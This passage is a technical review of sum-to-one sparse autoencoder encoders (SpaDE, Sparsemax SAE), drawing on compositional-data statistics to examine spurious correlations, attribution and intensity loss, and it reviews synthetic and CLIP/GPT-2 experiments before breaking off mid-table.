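Because the activations must sum to one, any feature whose activation varies must have a negative covariance with at least one other feature, even if the underlying concepts are independent. With only two features, the correlation is exactly −1.

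In a large dictionary the average effect is tiny. If n features vary equally and every pair has the same correlation, that correlation is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.00002 for 49,152 features. However, the identity also holds within any group of inputs. Among inputs that activate the same five features, the same assumptions give a correlation of −0.25 for each pair. A researcher who looks only at inputs where two features are both active will therefore probably see much stronger negative correlations than the average across the dictionary.

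The fixed total can also create positive correlations. With scores (1.5, 1.2, 1.2), sparsemax returns about (0.53, 0.23, 0.23). Raising the first score to 1.8 gives about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13). As the first score varies, the other two activations rise and fall together, even though their own scores stay the same.

Statisticians have known about such effects for more than a century. Karl Pearson warned in 1897 that ratios with a common denominator can be correlated when the original quantities are not. Udny Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, derives the size of the effect. If three independent quantities have coefficients of variation v₁, v₂ and v₃ (standard deviation divided by mean), dividing the first two by the third produces a correlation of approximately

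v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

which is 0.5 when all three are equal. Yule's illustration is a set of measurements of three bones, grouped in threes at random. Proportions are a different case, because the denominator includes the numerators, and the covariance identity then forces some correlations to be negative. Around 1960 the geologist Felix Chayes criticized his colleagues for reading meaning into such correlations between the components of rocks.

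A more recent example, with many components, comes from microbiology. Sequencing measures what fraction of a sample's genetic material comes from each group of bacteria, but not how many bacteria there were. Friedman and Alm (2012), in *Inferring Correlation Networks from Genomic Survey Data*, examined such fractions from 18 sites on the human body. In the mid-vagina samples, one group of *Lactobacillus* dominated. Its fraction correlated negatively with those of many other groups, which correlated positively with one another. The same pattern appeared after Friedman and Alm shuffled the data to remove any real relationships between the groups.

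Friedman and Alm then developed SparCC, a method that estimates correlations between the original abundances. Measured against SparCC's results, ordinary correlation produced about three false links for every true one and missed 60% of the true links. In their simulations, some correlations changed sign.

The severity of the problem depended more on the effective number of components than on the actual number. The effective number accounts for how evenly the total is divided, and equals the exponential of the Shannon entropy. A code with one activation of 0.9 and a hundred activations of 0.001 has 101 active features but an effective number of only about 2.2. Dictionaries with tens of thousands of atoms could therefore have the same problem if a few features take most of the weight.

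Friedman and Alm found that shuffling each feature's activations across inputs to catch false correlations, then discarding any correlations that survive, can create false confidence. Groups that really do rise and fall together act like a single larger group, which makes the distortion worse. Shuffling breaks up these groups, so it underestimates how many false correlations the original data contain.

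### Log-ratios and the problem of zeros

Recovering the original correlations from proportions alone is difficult. In 1966 Chayes and the statistician William Kruskal proposed a test for whether a correlation between proportions was stronger than the fixed total alone would produce. Kork (1977), in *Examination of the Chayes-Kruskal procedure for testing correlations between proportions*, concluded that it was essentially impossible even to identify which original correlations were non-zero, however large the sample. SparCC addresses this problem by assuming that there are many components and that most are not strongly correlated.

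John Aitchison, whose work from 1982 onward founded compositional data analysis, proposed studying ratios instead. Dividing every part of a sample by the same total leaves the ratio between any two parts unchanged. Taking the logarithm turns ratios into differences, which ordinary statistical methods handle more easily.

Ratios also stay the same if a researcher drops some of the parts and rescales the rest to total one, but correlations can change. Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues (2022), in *Aitchison’s Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On*, give an example from 6,799 soil samples in Northern Ireland. The correlation between lanthanum and yttrium was 0.479 when they used the proportions of all 52 elements, but −0.344 when they kept only the nine rare earths and rescaled them. A similar reversal could occur if someone removed the uninterpretable features from a sum-to-one code and rescaled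 the rest.

Log-ratios suit softmax because log(fᵢ/fⱼ) equals zᵢ − zⱼ, but under sparsemax the ratio of two activations can change even when neither of their scores does. If the third score in the worked example rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the code changes from (0.75, 0.25, 0) to about (0.667, 0.167, 0.167), and the ratio of the first activation to the second rises from 3 to 4. The difference between them stays at 0.5 because sparsemax subtracts the same τ from both scores. Competition from other features therefore doesn't change the difference between two activations in a sparsemax code, as long as both features remain active.

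Zeros cause a second problem, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. In the soil data, only 1.1% of the values were zero, and Greenacre and colleagues replaced each with two-thirds of the smallest positive value for that element. They considered replacement infeasible for a table of single-cell gene activity in which 92% of the entries were zero. If 50 of a dictionary's 49,152 features are active, 99.9% of the code is zero. In *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement*, Firth and Sammut (2023) add that conclusions are often very sensitive to the replacement constant, because the logarithms of numbers near zero are large and negative.

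Even a good rule for replacing zeros would misrepresent a sparsemax zero. In chemistry, a zero often means that the amount was below an instrument's detection limit, so a small positive number is a reasonable guess. In a sparsemax code, a zero means only that the score was at or below τ, which can happen even to a high score if another is higher still.

### When a negative correlation is real

Greenacre and Erb (2026) object to treating every negative correlation under a fixed total as false. In *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, they argue that these correlations are meaningful when the list of parts is complete and the total itself means something. In their data on the daily activities of 980 people in the United Kingdom, time spent working and time spent on leisure had a correlation of −0.59. A day has only 24 hours, so an extra hour of work leaves less time for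 everything else.

A sum-to-one code is complete in the sense that it includes every feature in the dictionary. But the encoder sets the total of one, which need not correspond to any limited quantity in the network. Without separate evidence that the network's own concepts compete for a fixed total, the constraint can't be defended on the same grounds as one on daily time use, where the hours must add up to 24.

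Greenacre and Erb's second dataset is a closer match. It records the stomach contents of fish as percentages of stomach volume, and the totals vary from fish to fish. They rescaled each fish's contents to total one because the biologist wanted to know what the fish chose to eat, not how much. They had to leave out one fish with an empty stomach, because a total of zero cannot be rescaled to one. A sum-to-one encoder cannot leave out an input this way, so its activations total one even when none of its concepts is present.

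When amounts matter, they recommend adding a "filler part" that brings every sample's total up to the largest in the dataset. This is the same construction as the zero atom, and they call the result "absolute data in disguise". Adding the filler requires knowing the original totals, which biologists often don't know.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because the encoder computes its scores before it imposes the total. They can correlate the scores instead of the activations, but they first need to remove any term the scores have in common. In SpaDE, each score contains the term −λ‖x‖², so the raw scores tend to fall together as the input norm grows. With inner-product scores, adding the same vector to every feature's encoder vector changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the code unchanged, so the code does not determine their common level.

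Subtracting the average score on each input solves this problem. This corresponds to the centered log-ratio, a version of Aitchison's method that compares each part with the geometric mean of all the parts. *Large Covariance Estimation for Compositional Data via Composition-Adjusted Thresholding* (2016) shows that, for p uncorrelated quantities with unit variance, this centering changes no covariance by more than 1/p, which is negligible in a large dictionary. However, centering also removes any real tendency for all the concepts to strengthen together. The scores of inactive features may also be unreliable, because sparsemax passes no gradient to them during training.

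### Co-occurrence maps and attribution

Researchers use co-occurrence maps to see which features tend to be active together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* multiplies the activations of each pair of features and adds up the products over all inputs. Hindupur and colleagues use the cosine similarity between two features' activations, which divides the same sum by the size of each feature's activations.

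Suppose two concepts appear together on 100 inputs, and each appears alone on another 100. If a feature's activation is 1 whenever its concept is present, the cosine similarity between the two features is 0.5. In a sum-to-one code, the features might each get 0.5 when they appear together and 1 when they appear alone, which lowers the similarity to 25/125, or 0.2. Counting how often both features are non-zero would restore the 0.5, unless competition had pushed one of them to zero. So when SpaDE shows less co-occurrence across concepts than other encoders, the fixed total may account for some of the difference.

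Attribution methods estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's output. A common approach multiplies the change in a feature's activation between two inputs by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies this approach to JumpReLU dictionaries for a Gemma model. Only features whose activations differ between the two inputs receive a non-zero score, which narrows 425,984 features to between about 10,700 and 31,100 per example. A sum-to-one code would make this filter less selective. If the inputs differed only in how much French they contained, the activation of an anger feature could still change, and that feature could receive some of the attribution.

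Gradients with respect to the scores can even have the wrong sign for the question a researcher has in mind. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the output with respect to activation i. For active features, Martins and Astudillo's formulas give

sparsemax: gradient for score i = gᵢ − (average of g over the active features)

softmax: gradient for score i = fᵢ(gᵢ − average of g weighted by activation)

If two features are active under sparsemax and their gradients are 4 and 2, subtracting the average of 3 gives gradients of +1 and −1 for their scores. Both features push the output up, but raising the second score lowers the output because it takes weight from the first feature, which has a stronger effect. The negative sign correctly describes the dictionary, but it does not show that the second concept lowers the output in the original network. When only one feature is active, its score has zero gradient,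 however important the feature is.

Researchers who study daily activities deal with this by specifying where the time comes from. Greenacre and Erb, for example, estimate that sleeping one hour less and working one hour more is associated with an increase of 0.065 on a four-point scale of self-rated health. They do not estimate the effect of an extra hour of work by itself, because that hour has to replace something else. Attribution for a sum-to-one code must also specify where a feature's added weight comes from. Taking it from a zero atom, if the dictionary has one, comes closest to measuring the effect of a single concept, since every other feature's contribution stays the same.

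## Controlled experiments where the concepts are known

We can work out algebraically what a fixed total can do to a code, but a trained dictionary may avoid the worst cases. Experimenters can test this by training dictionaries on data whose concepts they chose in advance. Most such evidence comes from the paper in which Hindupur and colleagues introduced SpaDE. Magnitude was secondary to their main aim, which was to show that every encoder builds in an assumption about how a network arranges its concepts and misses concepts that don't fit the assumption.

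### Receptive fields

A feature's receptive field is the set of inputs on which its activation is above zero. A feature can stand for a single concept only if its receptive field matches the region that the concept's inputs occupy. The encoder's formula limits the shapes a receptive field can take.

ReLU and JumpReLU features have flat boundaries, so they suit concepts that one such boundary can separate from everything else. TopK compares linear scores with one another, which produces wedges that meet at a point (the origin, unless the encoder first subtracts a bias). Wedges suit concepts that differ in direction, provided that each concept needs about the same number of features, since k never changes. A SpaDE feature is active on a patch of space around its prototype. If S is the set of active features, feature i belongs to it when

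‖x − wᵢ‖² < (average of ‖x − wⱼ‖² over S) + 1/(λ|S|)

A prototype can be farther from the input than the active prototypes are on average, but only up to a tolerance that shrinks as λ or the number of active features grows. This design suits concepts that lie far apart.

The three shapes also differ in what happens when an input grows without changing direction.

| Encoder | Receptive field | Effect of stretching the input |
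|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Each active feature's activation changes at a constant rate |
| TopK | Wedges that meet at the origin | The same features stay active, and their activations grow in proportion |
| SpaDE | A patch around the prototype | Weight moves to prototypes farther out, and the total stays at one |

### A ReLU encoder with changing weights

Putting SpaDE's distance scores into the formula for the sparsemax threshold gives

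fᵢ = max(2λ(wᵢ − w̄)·x − λ(‖wᵢ‖² − q) + 1/|S|, 0)

where w̄ is the average of the active prototypes and q is the average of their squared lengths. This is ReLU applied to a weighted sum of the input's entries plus a constant, as in an ordinary encoder. The equality is exact, but the weights and the constant change whenever the set of active features changes. Each feature measures the input along the line from the center of the active prototypes to its own.

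In the earlier example with prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, the first two features are active between 1 and 2, and the middle feature's activation is x − 1. Between 2 and 3, the last two are active, and its activation is 3 − x. The weight on the input changes from +1 to −1 because the other active feature changes. A SpaDE activation therefore describes the input's position relative to the other active prototypes, rather than how much of a fixed direction the input contains, as a ReLU score does.

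Hindupur and colleagues also write the encoder as the solution to a small optimization problem. For each input, it picks the code on the simplex that minimizes

Σ fᵢ‖x − wᵢ‖² + (1/2λ) Σ fᵢ²

The first term, which is also SpaDE's training penalty, favors nearby prototypes, and the second spreads the weight among them.

### Six clusters in a plane

For the first experiment, Hindupur and colleagues generated six round clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing one concept. The cluster centers are 60 degrees apart around the origin, at alternating distances of 1 and 3, and the points scatter around them with a standard deviation of about 0.15. They drew a million points per cluster and trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE dictionaries with 128 features each.

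They scored each feature as a detector of a cluster, using F1. F1 combines precision (the fraction of the feature's activations that fall in the cluster) with recall (the fraction of the cluster that activates the feature), and is 1 only when both are 1. Any activation above one millionth counted as a detection.

On an outer cluster, the best ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE features all reached an F1 of 1. On an inner cluster, SpaDE also reached 1, but ReLU and JumpReLU never exceeded about 0.5. This is because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster. If the clusters are equal in size, including one unwanted cluster limits F1 to about 0.67, and including two limits it to 0.5. The five best TopK features had middling scores on both clusters, although the best one captured the outer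 cluster well.

Reconstruction error barely reflected these differences, since it was similar for all four encoders by the end. When Hindupur and colleagues allowed many active features, TopK had the lowest error because it used two features as axes, which can describe every point in the plane without identifying any cluster.

SpaDE isolates the inner clusters using features with prototypes near the origin, and other features cover the outer clusters. A point's magnitude, or distance from the origin, therefore helps determine which features are active, instead of how active they are.

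The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because no two clusters share a direction. If two did, SpaDE could give them separate features, and an increase in one concept would look like one concept replacing another, as in the earlier example with atoms for weak, medium and strong anger.

One sign of this behavior in the trained dictionaries is that histograms of SpaDE's activations have a second peak away from zero, as expected from features that mark cluster membership. However, the clusters contained little variation in strength, so the histograms cannot show how SpaDE would have encoded such variation.

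### Clusters of different dimension, grammar and images

The second dataset tests whether an encoder can use more features for more complex concepts. Its five clusters lie in a 128-dimensional space and vary along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, but have about the same total variance. The dictionaries had 512 features. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, whereas the other three encoders adjusted the number of active features. At one setting, SpaDE's number of active features nearly matched the dimension of every cluster.

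TopK with k = 32 compensated on the larger clusters by raising the activations of the features it was already using. An encoder with a fixed total activation cannot do this and has to use more features or longer atoms.

Next, Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar modeled on English, then trained dictionaries with 256 features on its middle layer. The known concepts were parts of speech. SpaDE's best features reached an F1 of 1, and it was the only encoder whose features did not co-occur across parts of speech. The comparison somewhat favored the other encoders, because they were each represented by their best result from a range of penalty weights or values of k, while SpaDE reused a penalty weight that had worked on the artificial clusters. SpaDE's codes for the same part of speech also varied with its position in the sentence, while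 the other encoders' codes were more uniform.

The last experiment used DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, and about 1,500 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. The dictionaries had only 200 features, fewer than the 768 entries in the activation vector. SpaDE had the best class detectors overall and reached an F1 of 1 for four classes: tench (a fish), English springer spaniel, French horn and gas pump. Other SpaDE features responded to parts of objects, such as fins, snouts and church windows. Some SpaDE features did co-occur across classes here, but only in certain pairs, while co-occurrence was widespread in the other dictionaries.

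None of these experiments varied the intensity of one concept while holding the others fixed. Their labels record which cluster, part of speech or class an input belongs to, but not how strongly it belongs. F1 also doesn't depend on the size of an activation once it passes the cutoff, so a dictionary could get a perfect score even if its activations carried no information about intensity.

### Mutually exclusive concepts

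Hindupur and colleagues say they focused on concepts where "the presence of one concept implies the absence of others". In their data, each point belongs to one cluster, and each word in the grammar has one part of speech. Competition between features is useful on such data, but not when concepts are independent. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that the expected pattern of co-occurrence may differ for overlapping concepts.

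They also warn that SpaDE can learn overly specialized features when sparsity is enforced too strongly. On the six-cluster data, an automatic grouping of the SpaDE codes split one cluster into two. Separate features for weak and strong versions of one concept would also be over-specialized, unless the network treats the two versions as separate concepts.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested SpaDE on concepts that occur together. They generated 382,459 English sentences from a grammar and labeled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of dictionary on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. To make two concepts correlate, they oversampled sentences that combined them, such as positive sentences about science.

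For each concept, Mueller and colleagues found the feature whose activation correlated best with the label. SpaDE's average correlation fell only once the correlation between the two concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5, so a fixed total does not stop features from tracking concepts that occur together. But they name TopK and a design trained on differences between pairs of inputs, not SpaDE, as the strongest dictionaries. Supervised classifiers did much better than either, except at the highest correlations.

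The dictionaries differed greatly in sparsity, so these results do not measure what is lost by forcing activations to sum to one. On Pythia-70M, about 41% of SpaDE's features were active on a typical input, compared with 2.4% of TopK's. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 3% and 0.6%. As the correlation between the two concepts rose from 0 to 1, the variance SpaDE explained on Gemma-2-2B fell from 90.6% to 84.5%. The variance TopK explained fell by a similar amount, from 78.1% to 73.1%, so the decline may have little to do with the sum-to-one rule.

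Mueller and colleagues used only categorical labels. Sentiment, for example, took one of three values, so a sentence could not be labeled slightly or extremely positive. They suggest continuous concepts as an extension.

### Two changes at once

SpaDE differs from a ReLU dictionary in both its scores and its nonlinearity. In a companion article, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) credit the distance scores for SpaDE's sensitivity to magnitude, but their experiments always changed the scores and the nonlinearity together.

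On the six clusters, either change could have been enough. Consider first a distance score without a fixed total:

fᵢ = max(r² − ‖x − wᵢ‖², 0)

This feature is active inside a circle of radius r around its prototype. The center of an inner cluster is 1.73 away from the nearest other center, so a circle of radius 0.8 would contain almost all of the cluster and exclude the other clusters. The feature would reach an F1 of nearly 1 without competition between features.

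A sparsemax encoder that uses inner products instead of distances can produce any code that SpaDE can, provided each feature has a free bias. As the earlier expansion of the squared distance showed, the input's squared length drops out of SpaDE, leaving the score 2λwᵢ·x − λ‖wᵢ‖². This is a linear score plus a bias, so the inner-product encoder can compute it exactly. Under sparsemax, distance scoring ties each bias to the length of its prototype, which may make good solutions easier to find but doesn't make new ones possible.

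SpaDE's success on the inner clusters is therefore not evidence for the sum-to-one rule in particular. A fair comparison would need at least four dictionaries, one for each combination of score and nonlinearity. It would also need to control for the penalty, which differed between encoders, and the scale λ, which Hindupur and colleagues trained for SpaDE but kept fixed for the others.

### The missing experiment

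A direct test of lost intensity would start from artificial activations in which every concept has its own independent intensity:

x = Σ bᵢcᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the known direction of concept i, bᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its intensity. The experimenter would draw every bᵢ and cᵢ independently, train dictionaries with and without the requirement that activations sum to one, and match each concept to the feature that best detects it.

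The main measurement would raise the intensity of one concept in steps while holding the rest of the input fixed. If the code measures intensity, the matched feature should rise steadily and features for unrelated concepts should not change. In a simple case, three perpendicular concepts each have an intensity of 1, and the encoder's scores equal the intensities. Sparsemax gives each feature 0.33. Raising the first concept to 1.5 changes the code to (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), and raising it to 2 changes the code to (1, 0, 0). The other two concepts are now missing from the code, although they still have an intensity of 1 in the input. Raising the first concept further, to 5, does not change the code.

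Training could delay this by shrinking the scores, but only so far. If absent concepts score zero, sparsemax excludes them from the code only when the scores of the present concepts total at least one. An encoder scaled to meet this condition on weak inputs will produce much larger scores on strong ones, where differences between scores can exclude weaker concepts from the code. A sparsemax encoder should therefore have more trouble with a wide range of intensities than with a narrow range, unless it learns something like the zero atom.

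A second measurement would check whether the intensity is missing from the code or stored elsewhere in it. The experimenter could train a regression to predict each cᵢ, first from the matched feature alone and then from the whole code. If only the second prediction is accurate, intensity is encoded in which features are active, as in the example with separate atoms for weak, medium and strong anger. If both fail, the intensity is gone or too hard to recover. The experimenter could then add a zero atom, or multiply the reconstruction by the stored input norm, to see which repairs work in practice.

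### Synthetic benchmarks that come close

Two papers from 2026 include most of what this experiment needs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used almost exactly this formula to generate 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 concepts present at a time and independent log-normal intensities. But they measured only whether the atoms pointed in the right directions, and none of their four encoders forced feature activations to a fixed sum.

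Their results suggest checking that an ordinary dictionary can find the concepts before testing the effect of a fixed total. If it cannot, comparing its activations with the concepts' intensities will not show what fixing the total changes. When all concepts were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, but the other three encoders recovered almost none while still explaining about two-thirds of the variance. When frequencies varied, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. The equal-frequency data, with TopK as the baseline, would therefore be a sensible place to begin. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also supports starting with an easy case, because in its experiments on synthetic data, ordinary dictionaries fully recovered the true features only when those features were extremely sparse.

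*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic benchmark, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions and about 34 present at a time. Some concepts correlate, and many belong to hierarchies in which related concepts exclude each other. Each concept has its own distribution of intensities. In the standard version, the spread is typically only a little over a tenth of the mean before the hierarchy adds more, so an encoder has little variation in intensity to lose.

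In one ablation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise the standard deviation of every concept's intensity from 0.5 to 10 while keeping the mean between 4 and 5. With a wide spread, all five encoders became worse at detecting which concepts were present. They explain that a weak concept is hard to tell apart from the noise that overlapping directions create. The concepts' directions became easier to find, however, and a ReLU dictionary with an L1 penalty found them best. Variation in intensity therefore makes detection harder even without a fixed total, and a test of sum-to-one encoders would have to separate this effect from that of the constraint.

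None of the five encoders forces its activations to sum to a fixed total, and the benchmark scores only reconstruction, atom directions and whether features are on or off. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the scores for atom directions and on/off detection as the ground truth for judging other metrics, so a metric could pass that check without being sensitive to intensity. An intensity score should be easy to add, since the generator already draws a true coefficient for every concept on every input.

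The test would also need to match the average number of active features across encoders. In the toy experiments of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an ordinary dictionary with too few active features mixed correlated concepts, even when their directions were perpendicular. Sparsemax has no setting for the number of active features, so the experimenter would have to adjust the scale of the scores or the penalty until the averages matched.

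SynthSAEBench also lets researchers turn mutual exclusion on or off, which could show how much SpaDE's advantage depends on it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plan a softer version that uses a softmax to imitate the sums of weighted averages proposed in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. A sum-to-one encoder should do relatively well on such data, because the concepts would already share a total.

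## Sum-to-one dictionaries trained on real vision and language models

Nobody knows in advance which concepts a real network represents, so researchers judge a dictionary by how closely it reconstructs the activations, how well the network runs on the reconstructions, and whether the inputs that activate a feature have something in common. These measures can show whether a sum-to-one code loses something the network needs, but they don't compare a feature's activation with the intensity of a concept. SpaDE's results on DINOv2 came from a dictionary of only 200 features. Wang and colleagues, who presented the Sparsemax SAE at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, worked at a much larger scale, training dictionaries on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and on the language model GPT-2 Small.

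### How the Sparsemax SAE works

The Sparsemax SAE computes its scores with attention, where the activation vector x supplies the query and a set of learned vectors c₁, c₂, … supplies the keys. A further learned matrix turns the same vectors into values, which are the dictionary's atoms. Sparsemax turns the scores into the code, and the reconstruction is the average of the values, weighted by the code. Wang and colleagues train on reconstruction error alone. They expect the shared vectors to make the encoder and decoder work together better than two independent sets of weights would.

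Let W_Q and W_K be the matrices that produce the query and the keys, and d the number of entries in x. Once training ends, the matrices are fixed, and the score simplifies to an ordinary inner product:

zᵢ = x · eᵢ, where eᵢ = W_Q W_Kᵀ cᵢ / √d

So the encoder is a standard linear encoder without a bias. Sharing the vectors mostly saves parameters. With CLIP's 768 entries and 49,152 features, the design needs about 39.5 million parameters, compared with 75.5 million for a separate encoder and decoder.

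Because the Sparsemax SAE has no bias, changing the length of x never changes the order of the scores. The same feature therefore gets the largest weight at every length, and only the spread of the weights can change. SpaDE can give the largest weight to one prototype when anger is weak and to another when it is strong.

As in the earlier example of scaled scores, scaling up an input concentrates the weights, so the number of active features can only fall or stay the same. A short activation vector can therefore activate more features than a long one with the same mix of concepts. This complicates the main argument for the design, because Wang and colleagues interpret the number of active features as a measure of the input's complexity. They illustrate this with a simple image that activates two features and a busier one that activates six. Dividing each input by its norm would remove the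 effect of length, but they describe no such step.

### Recognizing images from a few features

For CLIP, Wang and colleagues took activations from near the end of the image encoder, with one vector for each of 196 image patches and one for the whole image. They trained the dictionaries on about 2.6 million patches from ImageNet. The baselines included ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries, and the gated design of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which uses separate weights to choose the active features and to set their sizes. BatchTopK, described in the forum post of the same name, keeps the k × n highest activations across a batch of n inputs, so some inputs can have more than k active features and others fewer. After training, it uses a single threshold for all features instead of comparing activations within the batch.

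Their main test asks how much a few features reveal about an image. For each class, they find the n features that activate most often on training images. They set all other features to zero, put the reconstruction back into CLIP, and check whether CLIP still picks the right class name. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the accuracies in percent were:

| Dictionary | 1 feature | 10 features | 50 features | All features |
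|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.1 | 22.2 | 34.9 | 63.7 |
| JumpReLU | 3.5 | 35.0 | 40.9 | 63.0 |
| Gated | 5.6 | 35.5 | 50.2 | 62.5 |
| TopK | 3.4 | 32.6 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| BatchTopK | 1.6 | 27.8 | 58.5 | 61.1 |
| Sparsemax SAE | 10.9 | 42.1 | 59.9 | 65.1 |

CLIP without a dictionary scored 67.3%. Across the eleven datasets in the supplement by Wang and colleagues, the Sparsemax SAE had the highest one-feature accuracy on all except pet breeds. With 50 features it led on nine, but its lead was under two percentage points on seven of those.

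The large one-feature advantage probably comes partly from how the test chooses features. A feature that activates on almost every image would rank first for every class without helping to tell the classes apart. This seems to have happened to BatchTopK, which with one feature scored 10.0% on satellite images with ten classes and 0.99% on photographs of 100 aircraft types, about what guessing would give. Sparsemax can remove a weak, generic feature when more specific ones score higher, so such a feature is less likely to rank first for every class. That would be a real benefit of competition between features, but it would come from which features are active rather than how strongly they activate.

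It is also unclear which class's features the test keeps for a given image. If it keeps those of the correct class, that choice reveals part of the answer. This would help explain why, with 50 features, all six dictionaries did better on the satellite images than CLIP's own activations did (47.8% for the Sparsemax SAE against 38.6%). Wang and colleagues see such results as a sign that the learned concepts generalize, and suggest that keeping only the top features removes noise.

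Masking also breaks the sum-to-one rule. If the one remaining feature has a weight of 0.3, the reconstruction is 0.3 times its atom rather than a weighted average. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum would restore the total, but Wang and colleagues don't mention doing this. The omission probably has a limited effect, because the Sparsemax SAE has no constant vector, so rescaling would change only the length of the masked reconstruction, and CLIP's later layers normalize their inputs. Some effect could remain, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalized vector.

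### What the ablation separates

Wang and colleagues changed the nonlinearity and the attention design one at a time. These are again ImageNet accuracies in percent:

| Version | 1 feature | 10 features | 50 features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary design | 3.1 | 22.2 | 34.9 | 63.7 |
| ReLU, attention design | 3.9 | 24.1 | 36.3 | 63.9 |
| Sparsemax, ordinary design | 7.9 | 39.7 | 55.3 | 64.7 |
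| Sparsemax, attention design | 10.9 | 42.1 | 59.9 | 65.1 |

Sparsemax accounts for most of the improvement. Sparsemax alone raises one-feature accuracy by 4.8 points, while attention alone adds 0.7. With 50 features, the gains are 20.5 and 1.5 points.

However, besides fixing the sum of the activations, replacing ReLU with sparsemax removes the L1 penalty, makes the threshold depend on the other scores, and changes how many features are active. The ablation can't separate these effects. A ReLU dictionary with a different penalty weight might have narrowed the gap, but Wang and colleagues used a single weight of 0.001 for all the ReLU-based baselines.

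The Sparsemax SAE also activated fewer features per input than the TopK baselines, with an average of 24 compared with k = 32. Wang and colleagues retrained TopK and BatchTopK with k = 24 and tested them on Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes.

| Dictionary | 1 feature | 10 features | 50 features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 32 | 8.6 | 30.2 | 57.9 | 55.0 |
| TopK, k = 24 | 1.0 | 42.9 | 66.8 | 47.7 |
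| BatchTopK, k = 32 | 6.5 | 49.0 | 68.4 | 75.4 |
| BatchTopK, k = 24 | 7.4 | 49.5 | 69.4 | 75.6 |
| Sparsemax SAE | 26.1 | 59.2 | 69.5 | 80.0 |

Matching the average number of features shrinks BatchTopK's disadvantage at 50 features from 1.1 points to 0.1, but leaves a gap of almost 19 points at one feature. BatchTopK also lets the number of active features vary between inputs, so adaptive sparsity alone doesn't seem to explain the one-feature result. However, the comparison covers one dataset, and the Sparsemax SAE still has the advantage of the attention design.

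### Reconstruction and coherence on images

The abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper credits the method with lower reconstruction loss, but the CLIP measurements in their supplement are less favorable.

| Measure | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Sparsemax SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance (lower is better) | 0.098 | 0.169 | 0.278 | 0.129 |
| Cosine similarity to the input | 0.953 | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.934 |
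| CKNNA, agreement about which inputs are neighbors | 0.812 | 0.701 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| Mean monosemanticity | 0.163 | 0.055 | 0.124 | 0.348 |
| Highest monosemanticity of any feature | 0.917 | 0.875 | 0.903 | 0.958 |

ReLU leads on the first three measures, possibly because it used more features. The supplement also reports a sparsity score, labeled L0, on which higher is better. ReLU scores 0.928 and the Sparsemax SAE scores 0.979. If this is the fraction of features at zero, ReLU had more than three times as many active features. That reading doesn't fit the rest of the paper, though, because a TopK dictionary with 32 of 49,152 features active would score 0.999, not the reported 0.966.

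The cosine similarities roughly indicate whether the fixed total made reconstructions too short. If the cosine between an input and its reconstruction is c, even a reconstruction of the best possible length leaves an error of 1 − c² as a fraction of the input's squared length. For the Sparsemax SAE, 1 − 0.934² is 0.128, almost the same as its unexplained variance of 0.129. Its errors therefore seem to be mainly in direction, not length, and the atoms probably grew long enough to cover the usual range of input norms. This comparison is approximate because it uses an average cosine and the variance is measured around the mean activation.

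BatchTopK left far more variance unexplained than TopK in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which raises doubts about how well they tuned the baselines. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) also trained dictionaries on CLIP, though on its final image embeddings. They found that BatchTopK explained slightly more variance than TopK at all six sparsity levels, although it used a few more active features.

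The monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. The Sparsemax SAE's mean score is more than twice the ReLU SAE's. Greater sparsity may contribute, because a feature that activates on fewer images can be more selective, but it can't be the whole explanation, since TopK scored lowest even though it is listed as sparser than ReLU. The score is good evidence that the features are coherent, but it doesn't measure whether a feature's activation rises with the intensity of its concept.

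The failure cases in the supplement show one way shares can mislead. For a picture of a child eating an apple, three of the strongest features stood for a baby, a cute girl and a playing girl, and covered similar parts of the image. No apple feature was among the strongest. If several features describe nearly the same thing, they split the fixed total, so each one's share understates the concept. The apple may also be missing because the dictionary didn't learn a good feature for it.

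### Text reconstruction

On GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of four sizes on a billion tokens. These are the normalized squared errors on held-out OpenWebText, a collection of web pages:

| Dictionary | 3,072 features | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| JumpReLU | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Gated | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.489 |
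| TopK | 0.014 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| BatchTopK | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
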